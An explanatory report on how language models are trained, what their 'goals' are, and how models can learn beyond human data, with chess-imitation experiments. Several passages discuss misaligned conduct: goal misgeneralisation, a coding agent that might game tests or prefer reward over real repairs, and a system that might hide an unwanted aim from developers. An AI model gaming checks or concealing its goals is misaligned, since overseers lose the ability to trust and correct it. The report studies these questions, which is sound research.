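# Capability Learned from Human Data and the Goals of AI Systems

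## How AI systems are trained, and what capability and goals mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or part of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, as do software agents that write and repair code for users. The estimates come from a neural network, a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights. An automatic procedure then adjusts them a little at a time, using a very large body of data, much of it text and images that people made.

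This way of building AI systems is relevant to two questions: how much their ability depends on thinking that people have already done, and whether a very capable system must have any particular goal. Making progress on either question requires understanding what training does and what words like "capability" and "goal" mean for a program.

### One bug, three stages

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, divides training into pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and a last stage that often uses reinforcement learning (RL). To see what each stage does, suppose a program that handles dates crashes on 29 February. A user files a bug report. A developer finds the faulty line, writes a correction (a patch), and adds a test, a small piece of code that fails without the patch and passes with it. The project's public record now contains the report, the patch, and the test.

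In pretraining, that record is a few thousand tokens (words or fragments of words) among trillions. The network takes in the text up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

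averaged over all the texts, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. The formula has no term for whether the patch works. A correct patch earns credit only because it is what the developer wrote, and a wrong answer that somebody posted in the same thread earns credit on the same terms. The record is rich material all the same: logs of changes, patches and closed reports amount to "implicit demonstrations" of how developers improve code, in the phrase of *Confucius Code Agent* (2025). The result of pretraining is a base model. Given a fresh bug report, a base model may continue with a patch, or with a second user's complaint about the same crash, since both are common on such pages.

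Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every step of one such training run, including the data. Their models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in a first phase and another 100 billion in a second, which the team weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the larger model, these phases and a short one on long documents took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine, though these times don't measure how much ability each stage adds. The second phase already contained instructions and worked reasoning, so pretraining and the later stages are less distinct than their names suggest. The data also no longer comes only from humans. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists synthetic data from other models as part of the training data for Claude Opus 5, along with public web pages and public and private datasets.

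Fine-tuning replaces the mass of pretraining text with selected examples of a task done well. For bug fixing, an example is a trajectory: the bug report, followed by repeated rounds of reasoning, an action such as opening a file, and the computer's response, until a patch is ready. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two existing models attempt thousands of such tasks, discarded the failed attempts and the bugs that the models always or never solved, and trained a third model on the rest. As in pretraining, the third model learns to raise the probability of the next token, but only for the reasoning and actions, not for the computer's responses. According to *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), every model response kept in such data becomes a target, so a student model also learns any pointless detours in an otherwise successful example. Pretraining on human text is imitative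 learning because the model learns to produce what people produced in the same context. Fine-tuning is also imitation, but in this case the model imitates people indirectly, through the teacher models.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying examples. Song and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model a bug, let it make four separate attempts to fix it, and ran the project's tests on each result. An attempt scored 1 if it passed every test, including those checking that existing features still worked, and 0 otherwise. The training procedure compares each score with the average of the other three. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and that of each failure is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actions in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable.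 Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the score comes from an automatic check. For tasks that a program can't check, such as giving advice, developers commonly take the score from a second model trained on people's ratings.

If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), RL on software tasks is often intractable without fine-tuning first, because a model that writes broken code hardly ever produces an attempt that earns a reward. But Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo 3 by RL directly from the base model, though the second phase of that model's training had already included instructions.

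Song and colleagues list a score of 6.2% for their starting model on a benchmark of 500 real reports from open-source projects, 57.8% after fine-tuning, and 61.4% after RL. The first score comes from a run with different agent software, so training may not account for all of the first increase. Several other openly available models had already scored above 70%. These scores only illustrate the training stages in one project.

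### Search, capability and goals

Search means trying possibilities and keeping those that work. The developer who tests three explanations of the crash is searching. A profession searches when, over decades, it drops conventions that cause crashes and keeps those that don't. RL is a search over attempts. A finished model can also be used in a search, without any change to its weights. Song and colleagues had their model write eight patches per bug and used another model to pick the most promising one, which raised the success rate from 61.4% to 70.8%.

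Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task, regardless of what it tends to do undirected. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical definition. A model is capable of a task if people can get it to do the task well by rewording the prompt or training it a little more, and can do so quickly compared with teaching the task from scratch. By this definition, a base model that answers a bug report with another complaint may still be capable of fixing the bug. The definition is imprecise about how much fine-tuning still counts as "quick", and Shah and colleagues call it provisional.

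In this report, a goal is an outcome that a system steers towards reliably across varied situations. A system can have a goal in this sense without feelings or conscious wishes. Shah and colleagues similarly count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing a certain task well, and do not require any "desire" or inner representation of the aim.

A final goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. For the developer, passing tests is instrumental and working software is closer to the final goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will lead to it. For example, developers reward passing tests because the end is hard to measure.

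### Why the training objective does not fix the goal

People use "the goal" of an AI system to mean several different things. One is the training objective, the quantity used to adjust the weights during training. At first this is the probability of the next token, and later it is the test score. Developers write this objective and revise it. For example, early in RL, Song and colleagues' model sometimes kept writing and revising tests without submitting a patch. About a fifth of its attempts ran out of time or space and scored zero, although roughly 24% of these had fixed the bug. The team therefore began giving half the reward for a working patch from an unfinished attempt.

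A user's request, such as "stop the crash on 29 February and leave the tests alone", reaches the model as more text in the prompt and applies to one conversation. The acquired goal is what the system reliably steers towards after training. Nobody writes this goal down; it is a product of the weights. It might be to do what users ask or to make tests pass by any means, or it might be a set of habits with no single aim.

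The training objective influences which goal a system learns but doesn't determine it, because training can only compare behaviour in the situations it includes. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of the weights may do equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere, and that which one emerges depends on the learning method's biases and on chance, such as the random starting values. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game in which an agent receives reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training the coin was at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but it gave both aims the same score as long as they coincided.

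Shah and colleagues found the same thing in a richer setting. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, steering round obstacles and collecting negative reward that it could observe. Its abilities had carried over to the new situation but served the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, its abilities failed to carry over, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better model of the world can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

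Language models show it too, even without RL. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older DeepMind model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns. In each example, the computer first asked the user for the missing values. When the model was then given 6 + 2, which has no missing values, it asked "What's 6?". Because every example included asking first, the examples were consistent with both "ask when you need to" and "always ask".

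The objective still matters. In another of their experiments, an agent trained only on short games full of monsters kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on longer games, some of them with the monsters already dead, didn't do this. More varied training rules out more of the wrong aims that would otherwise fit the training, but it can't rule out those that agree with the right aim in every situation the developers included.

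Very different goals could explain the bug-fixing model's behavior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a rating from another model. The agent could earn high reward because it wants reward itself, because it wants some distant outcome and sees high reward as the way to get it, or because it has a mix of narrow drives that together produce high-reward behavior. The argument identifies possible motivations but gives no evidence that any given model has them. But the consequence that *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* draws out holds generally: models that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently afterwards.

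### What would count as evidence of a goal

Researchers look at a model's choices to learn about its goals, because its own description of them is weak evidence. A language model has learned from many passages in which people describe their aims, and later training may have rewarded some self-descriptions over others, so it can produce a fluent account of its goals whether or not that account matches what it does. A system with an aim its developers would dislike might also have reason to hide it.

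One sign that a system is pursuing a goal is that it performs consistently when superficial features of the task change. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model navigate a grid to a goal square. They mirrored the grid, rotated it, and swapped start and finish, none of which changes the difficulty, and found no significant difference in performance. When they put a locked door in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, as one would expect of a system that handles instrumental goals. But when they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This may be because keys are usually useful in the games and stories people write, but the experiment did not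 test this explanation.

Another sign is effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how much of its ability a model actually puts to use. If $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ the result of acting at random and $R^*$ the result it would get by using its abilities in full, then

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

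Suppose random stacking gives a 14-centimetre tower, full use of the model's skill would give 18, and the model builds 17. The score is then 3/4. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1, because the measure separates skill from effort. Everitt and colleagues estimated $R^*$ by testing the component skills one at a time. Most models scored below 1. They often measured a block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In another test, the tower collapsed partway through, and the researchers checked whether the model rebuilt it or gave up. The team ran the tests in March and April 2025, and some of the models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, were already old by then. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies to them.

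Both experiments specified the goal in the prompt, so they measure how steadily a model pursues what it has just been told to do. That isn't yet evidence of an aim acquired in training, which would require a choice where the candidate aims lead to different actions. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes such a choice for reward. An agent counts as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward to finishing the task when it can have only one. For the bug-fixer, one could offer a case where a real repair fails a faulty test and a fake repair passes it, then vary the language, the project and the wording to see whether the model's choice stays the same.

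Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. A mouse running through a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Its run fits all three descriptions, and one can always divide them further. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right that no experiment will isolate a single correct description, but many of the differences that matter in practice are coarse enough to test. "Collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" fit the same run until somebody moves the coin, and then only one of them predicts where the agent goes. Arghal and colleagues add a second kind of evidence. They recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the planned moves from the network's internal activity. Such evidence helps to interpret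 failures in behavioural tests, which may come from a lack of skill rather than the lack of a goal.

### Two separate questions

The first question in this report is how much of a model's ability comes from search that people had already done and written down, and how far a system can go beyond that. The second is whether high capability alone requires a system to have particular final goals. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, it does not, because more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

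Knowing where a model's capability came from is not enough to know its goals. If every skill a model has came from human writing, it would have a good grasp of what people mean by honesty, but a model can know what a concept means without being moved by it, as *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants. If every skill instead came from RL on tests, the model's scores would not reliably show its goals, as the sphere-following agent illustrates. The same essay does argue that an early grounding in human concepts makes it more likely that those concepts will structure what a model pursues. This claim is about what a particular kind of training tends to produce, and it could be true even if capability itself required no goal at all.

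## What human data contains and how prediction stores it

The developer who fixed the 29 February crash tested three explanations before one held up, but the project's public record contains only one patch. Much useful writing also comes after failed attempts that it leaves out. A baker who publishes a bread recipe has usually thrown away some flat loaves, and a two-page proof may follow months of failed approaches. Human text therefore records the results of search, and a network that learns to predict the text can pick up those results without repeating the attempts.

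### Results that outlive the people who found them

Other animals also learn by trial and error, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Humans pass on part of what they learn through speech, demonstration and writing, so each generation can start from the results of earlier ones. To estimate roughly how much faster this is, suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while natural selection makes one round of changes to the species' genes. If only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches the next generation, culture gathers information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. These inputs are guesses, and an adjustment in a brain is not equivalent to a round of selection, so the calculation supports only the conclusion that the gap is very large.

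Pretraining draws on the same inheritance. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) bases a general view of AI on this point. It compares large models with writing, print, libraries and markets, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know but loses most of the detail. A model also loses detail in summarising an enormous body of text and images, but users can rearrange what it contains, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

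The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, has since developed the idea in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), which describes what models learn as formulas, such as the plots of stories or the standard layout of a scientific paper. A formula saves people from thinking a problem through again. In Shalizi's view, models give access to what the historian Jacques Barzun called intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored up in shared symbols, habits and chains of reasoning. Barzun distinguished intellect from intelligence itself, which belongs to one person and dies with its owner.

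Farrell and colleagues also conclude that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling them up won't change this. *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up essay, calls it a category error to think of them as self-motivated agents in the making. This conclusion doesn't follow from where the models' abilities came from. A person who learned a trade entirely from books can still practise it, and the bug-fixing model that Song and colleagues trained learned partly from scores on its own actions, not only by summarising text. The cultural account is strongest as a description of pretraining data, which is a separate matter from what a system does with that data.

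Texts also differ in how much search went into them. A widely used program has survived millions of runs, and a well-known proof has survived the scrutiny of other mathematicians. A rumour outlasts its competitors because people enjoy repeating it, and an advertisement because it sells, but nobody selected either for being true. Human data therefore contains good solutions to many problems, including how to persuade or amuse people, and the pretraining objective rewards predicting all of them.

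Images also reflect human choices. A person chose where to point the camera and which frames to keep, perhaps one in forty, which is why photo collections have more weddings than stairwells. A caption such as "our dog after his first swim" gives only the few facts that the writer thought worth telling. The label "melanoma" on a photograph of skin may rest on a pathologist's examination of tissue that the photograph doesn't show. By learning to predict captions and labels, a network learns some of the ways people categorize the world. But much of what it learns from the pictures themselves, such as how shadows fall or how water reflects a shoreline, comes from physics and doesn't depend on anyone having worked it out first.

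### What the record leaves out

People don't publish most of their failed attempts. Bread recipes leave out the loaves that didn't rise, and journals seldom print approaches that failed. Software projects do keep changes that developers later reversed, and forum threads keep wrong answers next to the corrections. But a reader who sees only the patch that fixed a crash doesn't learn how the developer ruled out other explanations, which would be useful when the next crash has a different cause. Developers of AI systems can fill part of this gap by recording whole trajectories for fine-tuning, including the failed attempts.

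Much skill is never written down. A baker, for example, knows by touch when dough is ready. Shalizi (2025) gives the examples of washing bottles in a laboratory and stretching canvases in a studio, which beginners learn by immersion and practice. Apprentices have no direct access to a master's mind, since, as Shalizi points out, culture always passes through an outward form, such as speech, a diagram, a handmade model or a physical demonstration. But an apprentice can watch the master's hands, try the job and hear what went wrong. Text preserves very little of this, and video preserves somewhat more.

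The gaps are also uneven. Shalizi says models have poor access to small and unwritten languages, and to traditions that are offline, secretive, old or very new. Shalizi also suspects that models may acquire the outward forms of a tradition without its underlying structure, which might sometimes be harmless and sometimes "a shambles". Researchers can check for this in the chess experiments below by comparing the student's play with its teacher's in unfamiliar positions.

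### How much labour the text represents

One can estimate how long it would take people to write a modern training set. Suppose the set has 10 trillion tokens and a token averages three quarters of an English word, which gives 7.5 trillion words. A writer who produces 500 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year writes a million words a year. The labour is then

$$\frac{10^{13}\times 0.75}{500\times 2000} = 7.5\times 10^{6}\ \text{work-years}$$

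or the whole 40-year careers of nearly 190,000 writers. The assumption of 10 trillion tokens is in line with current practice. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, that model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.4 million work-years. Tokens are an elastic unit, though. With the vocabularies of other models, the same text would amount to more than 15 trillion tokens, and the answer would rise above 11 million.

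*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the text used to train 64 language models. It assumes they write 30 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed that leaves almost no time for thought. At that rate, writing 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.1 million work-years. It would cost about $16 billion at the paper's assumed wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Both assumptions are meant to keep the estimate low. The same method values the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing. Higher pay explains some of that difference, and some of it must come from the reading, checking and rewriting that an estimate based on typing speed leaves out.

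None of these figures includes the time spent working out what to write. A mathematician might spend three years finding a result and a day typing it up. But training sets also contain copied passages, boilerplate and text that other models wrote, so 10 trillion training tokens contain less than 10 trillion tokens of original human writing. The estimate of millions of work-years is best read as a rough figure for the writing alone, with the time spent thinking in addition.

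### Why prediction requires a model of what produced the text

Pretraining raises the probability of the token that really came next, or equivalently lowers the prediction loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability. Let $p(w)$ be the probability that people continue a given passage with the token $w$, and $q(w)$ the probability that the model assigns to it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

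$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{divergence of model from data}}$$

The entropy measures how much people's continuations vary, and training can't reduce it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives every continuation the same probability that people give it. Training can therefore improve prediction only by bringing $q$ closer to $p$.

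For example, a collection of sentences might state how many days February had in each year from 1601 to 2000 under the modern calendar, with every year appearing equally often. The year determines the answer, so the entropy of the answer is zero and all of the loss is divergence. The table gives the average loss for three models, assuming the second and third each assign 99% probability to the answer their rule gives.

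| What the model has learned | Average loss per answer, in bits |
|---|---|
| 28 is more common than 29 | 0.80 |
| Every fourth year has 29 | 0.06 |
| Every fourth year has 29, except century years that 400 does not divide | 0.01 |

More than three quarters of the second model's loss comes from the years 1700, 1800 and 1900. To remove that loss, the model has to learn the exception for century years. Astronomers and calendar reformers took many centuries to establish that a plain four-year rule drifts against the seasons and to agree on a correction. The network can learn the correction from a list of dates, without observing the sun.

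This argument has two limits. With only 400 years in the collection, a network could also reach a low loss by memorising each one, so prediction favours a rule only when the cases are too many or too varied to store separately. Prediction also copies people's errors. If one sentence in fifty wrongly gave February 1900 a 29th day, the best predictor would give that mistake a probability of 2%.

The words in ordinary text usually come from a person with beliefs about a situation. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group. A human reader is certain that it means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero for that reader. A model that gives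 each group equal probability has a loss of $\log 2$, or one bit, all of which is divergence. Writers don't normally follow such a sentence with a comprehension question, but what they write next depends on who was afraid, and a model can't predict it well without some grasp of how officials and protests work.

The formula also explains how a small improvement in loss can go with a large improvement in ability. Arora and Goyal quote a formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens:

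$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

They interpret the constant 1.61 as the entropy of the text and the other two terms as the divergence. Increasing both weights and tokens tenfold, from 100 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, lowers the total loss by only about 7%, from 1.86 to 1.74. But it cuts the divergence, which includes the effect of misunderstandings like the one about the councilmen, by about half. These numbers hold only for that model design and that way of dividing text into tokens. No one can find the entropy from a model's loss on a single word, because separating natural variety from the model's errors requires knowing what people would have written.

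The remaining variety also depends on how far back a predictor can look. The name of the murderer in a detective story is hard to guess from the previous sentence and much easier to guess from the whole book. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to predict how a model's loss falls as its training data grows. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, while the random noise in measuring that link from a sample of $P$ tokens is about $P^{-1/2}$. A model can use a link only once it stands out from the noise, so the usable distance grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$, the loss should fall towards that floor as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. Cagnetta and colleagues measured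 both exponents in a set of children's stories and in Wikipedia articles, and the prediction matched the learning curves of small models they trained from scratch. If the same holds at larger scale, more data lets a network use longer stretches of text, where it can pick up the structure of an argument or the purpose of a document.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems falls smoothly towards a constant as models grow, and it interprets the constant as the entropy of the data. It also reports that when image models were fine-tuned to recognise objects in photographs, bigger models kept getting better at this even where their loss on the images themselves had levelled off. This is probably because texture and grain make up most of what is hard to predict in a photograph, while the category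 a person would name accounts for very little of it.

### Storing a chess program's search in a network

Amortisation means storing the results of past search in a network so that it gives a good answer directly. It is hard to test with text whether prediction does this, because nobody knows how much search went into a given page or how much of the page the model has memorised. Chess avoids both problems. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, used it to test how far amortisation could go.

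The team at Google DeepMind produced its training data with Stockfish 16, a chess program that assesses a position by searching through possible continuations. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, then gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Stockfish made all the evaluations, so the human games supplied only the positions.

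A network then learned to predict the estimates. Given a position and a move, it output a probability for each of 128 ranges of the chance of winning. It received none of the continuations that Stockfish had examined. The largest version had 270 million weights. To choose a move, the program ran the network once for each legal move and played the move with the highest predicted value, without searching through later moves.

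Chess players compare strength by Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. The table shows results from a tournament between programs and the share of 10,000 puzzles that each program solved completely. AlphaZero is an earlier DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million weights | 2025 | 88.9% |
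| Network, 136 million weights | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |

In 174 fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895. Memorisation can't explain this, because chess games reach new positions within a few moves and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. More data and larger networks both helped. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, the larger networks overfitted, doing well on the training positions and worse on new ones. With 100,000 games or more, the overfitting disappeared.

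The network was still rated 412 points below Stockfish, which would be expected to score about 91% against it. Ruoss and colleagues were unsure whether a larger network would close the gap. The network's rating was also lower against other programs (2299) than against people (2895). Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that the two groups of players are rated on different scales, and that programs exploit an occasional tactical blunder more reliably. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most of the network's losses to programs were each due to a single blunder.

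Other failures came from what the network could not represent. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a repeated position was about to produce a draw. In overwhelmingly won positions, several moves fell into the top band, and the network could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, the team used Stockfish's choice of move when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. The published ratings thus include a little help from search at the end of won games. The smallest network also did badly at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, with a rating of 1539 against 2054 in ordinary chess.

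In another comparison relevant to human text, Ruoss and colleagues trained three copies of the small network on 40 million examples each. The first learned the value of individual moves, the second the value of whole positions, and the third only which move Stockfish ranked best. The third played about 250 points worse than the other two. Their main explanation is that the best move alone gives no information about how good the alternatives were.

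### What later chess work has added

Later work has weakened the case for the "grandmaster" label. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids it because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and because nobody had tested such networks in slow games. Ratings also depend on the opponent. *CHSM8* (2026) re-rated the three DeepMind networks against Stockfish and obtained 2403 for the smallest, 2584 for the middle one and 2505 for the largest. The networks are clearly strong, but whether the largest is the best depends on the test.

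Part of the gap to the teacher came from the network's design. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network of 191 million weights on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, played against itself with search. The network represents the 64 squares in a way that suits how pieces move. It was rated 2374 when it chose each move from a single run, compared with 2299 for the largest DeepMind network on the same scale, and it used less than a fiftieth of the computation. Its rating rose to 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. The teacher also differed, but in a separate comparison of small networks, changing only how the network represented positions on the board added 83 points.

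Search during play still makes chess programs much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network rated 2418 when it judged each legal move once and 2858 when it guided a search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, on a standard list of computer ratings that uses its own scale.

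The form of the stored search is less clear. A network might hold an enormous set of patterns that point to good moves, or it might have learned to look ahead to some extent within a single run. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found signs that a Leela network represents future moves internally, and raised the possibility that the DeepMind network does too. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several lines of play. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned habits can override the look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues describe a pattern of this kind, in which a network's middle layers arrive at a winning move and the last layer replaces it with a safer one, so the network's play does not show everything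 it has stored. In their own tests on puzzles, when the Leela network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of about 270 million weights on the best moves from the DeepMind data, after removing every position with features that only promoted pawns can produce, such as a third queen. On boards with too many pieces of one kind, the network still made legal moves 97% of the time. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it made legal moves 90% of the time but found Stockfish's top move in only 2% of cases. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Fischer random chess. These results partly support Shalizi's suspicion. The network had learned the rules well enough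 to apply them almost anywhere, but its ability to choose good moves depended more on the position being familiar.

However, the same network rated about as high in Fischer random chess as in ordinary chess when it played against the mixture of people and programs on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, and so they also play worse in Fischer random.

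### From one chess program to many writers

The chess results show that a network can learn the outputs of a computationally intensive search by prediction alone and apply them to new cases. Predicting text can have a similar effect. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and rated 1755 against other programs, far below the specialised networks but well above a beginner. Nobody had labelled positions for it with Stockfish's estimates, but records of games are common on the web, and predicting them evidently taught it a fair amount of chess.

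Human text comes from millions of people who want different things, whereas Stockfish's moves come from a single source with a single aim. In another experiment, Monroe and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves people make in fast games on Lichess, given the board and both players' ratings. The largest version predicted the human move 57.1% of the time. Adding the seven previous positions to the input improved predictions substantially, although the current board already contains nearly everything that matters for finding the best move. Monroe and colleagues had expected that earlier moves might help because they reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Besides the good chess needed to predict Stockfish, a network that predicts people has to model who is playing and what they are trying to do.

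A page of text might be a doctor's advice, a sales pitch or a weak student's exam answer. A base model needs to represent good medicine to predict the doctor, and typical misunderstandings to predict the student. It stores both, and the prompt affects which it produces. Text also contains people's aims along with their solutions, which matters for what a model later pursues.

Human text also contains less information about rejected options than Stockfish's scores did. The DeepMind network learned from a score for every legal move, including the terrible ones. A published patch or recipe is more like the data of the third copy, which learned only the best moves and played about 250 points worse. That number shouldn't be applied to text, but one would expect a network to learn less from a record that omits most failures. A textbook does, however, give reasons and intermediate steps, which Stockfish's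 scores lacked. A network that learns to predict an explanation may learn part of the method as well as the answer. The chess data had no explanations, so the experiments can't show how much this compensates for the missing failures.

Miłosz and colleagues identify another problem with imitating a stronger player. The training games come from a player that searches. The student plays without search, so it makes mistakes that lead to positions the teacher would rarely have reached, and it has few examples of how to play them. A model that imitates expert programmers can have the same problem after its own first error, because the experts' code seldom contains that error and so seldom shows how to recover from it.

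Finally, Ruoss and colleagues could ask Stockfish about any position they liked, and did so 15 billion times, whereas web text is limited to what people have already written. Prediction has plenty to store when people have written a lot about a problem and its variations, but when they have written little, the network has to extend what it learned elsewhere. The results on Fischer random chess suggest that quality can fall in such cases even when the rules carry over. Farrell and colleagues likewise expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Ruoss and colleagues also thought it unlikely that a network trained this way would significantly outperform its teacher. That limit is natural with a single teacher, but a network that learns from many people, who have different knowledge and make different mistakes, may be able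 to do better than any one of them.

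## How a system can exceed the people it learned from

A chess program that learns only from weak players can end up stronger than all of them, because different people make different mistakes. Suppose that in every position a player has to choose between a right move and a wrong one, and that each player picks the right one 60% of the time, independently of the others. If three players vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

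$$0.6^3 + 3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4 = 0.648$$

A majority of 11 players is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Lowering a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses, has much the same effect as holding a vote. A network that has learned from all these players gives the right move a probability of about 60%. If the program draws its moves at random with the probabilities it has learned, it is no better than the players. Lowering the temperature makes likely moves more likely before the program draws one. At temperature $\tau$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.5, the right move's probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and at 0.1 it rises to 98%. Near zero, the program always plays the most common move, as a very large crowd would by voting. The right move can come first without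 a majority, for example if 40% of players find it and the rest scatter evenly over six bad moves.

Taking a majority vote or lowering the temperature doesn't help when most players make the same mistake. Suppose a position contains a trap, and 60% of players make the same wrong move while 40% find the right one. A majority of 11 players is then right only about 25% of the time, and a lower temperature makes the program fall into the trap more often. A player's overall accuracy doesn't show whether mistakes are shared. If everyone falls for the trap in 30% of positions and chooses correctly six times out of seven in the others, each player is still right 60% of the time, but a majority vote can't be right more than 70% of the time, however many players vote.

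Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea on real games. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher on average than the best of the experts who produced its data. With $k$ experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$, all equally represented, a perfect imitator that samples at temperature 1 has an average score of

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

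An average can't exceed its largest member, so in this setting the imitator needs something extra, such as low-temperature sampling, to beat the best expert.

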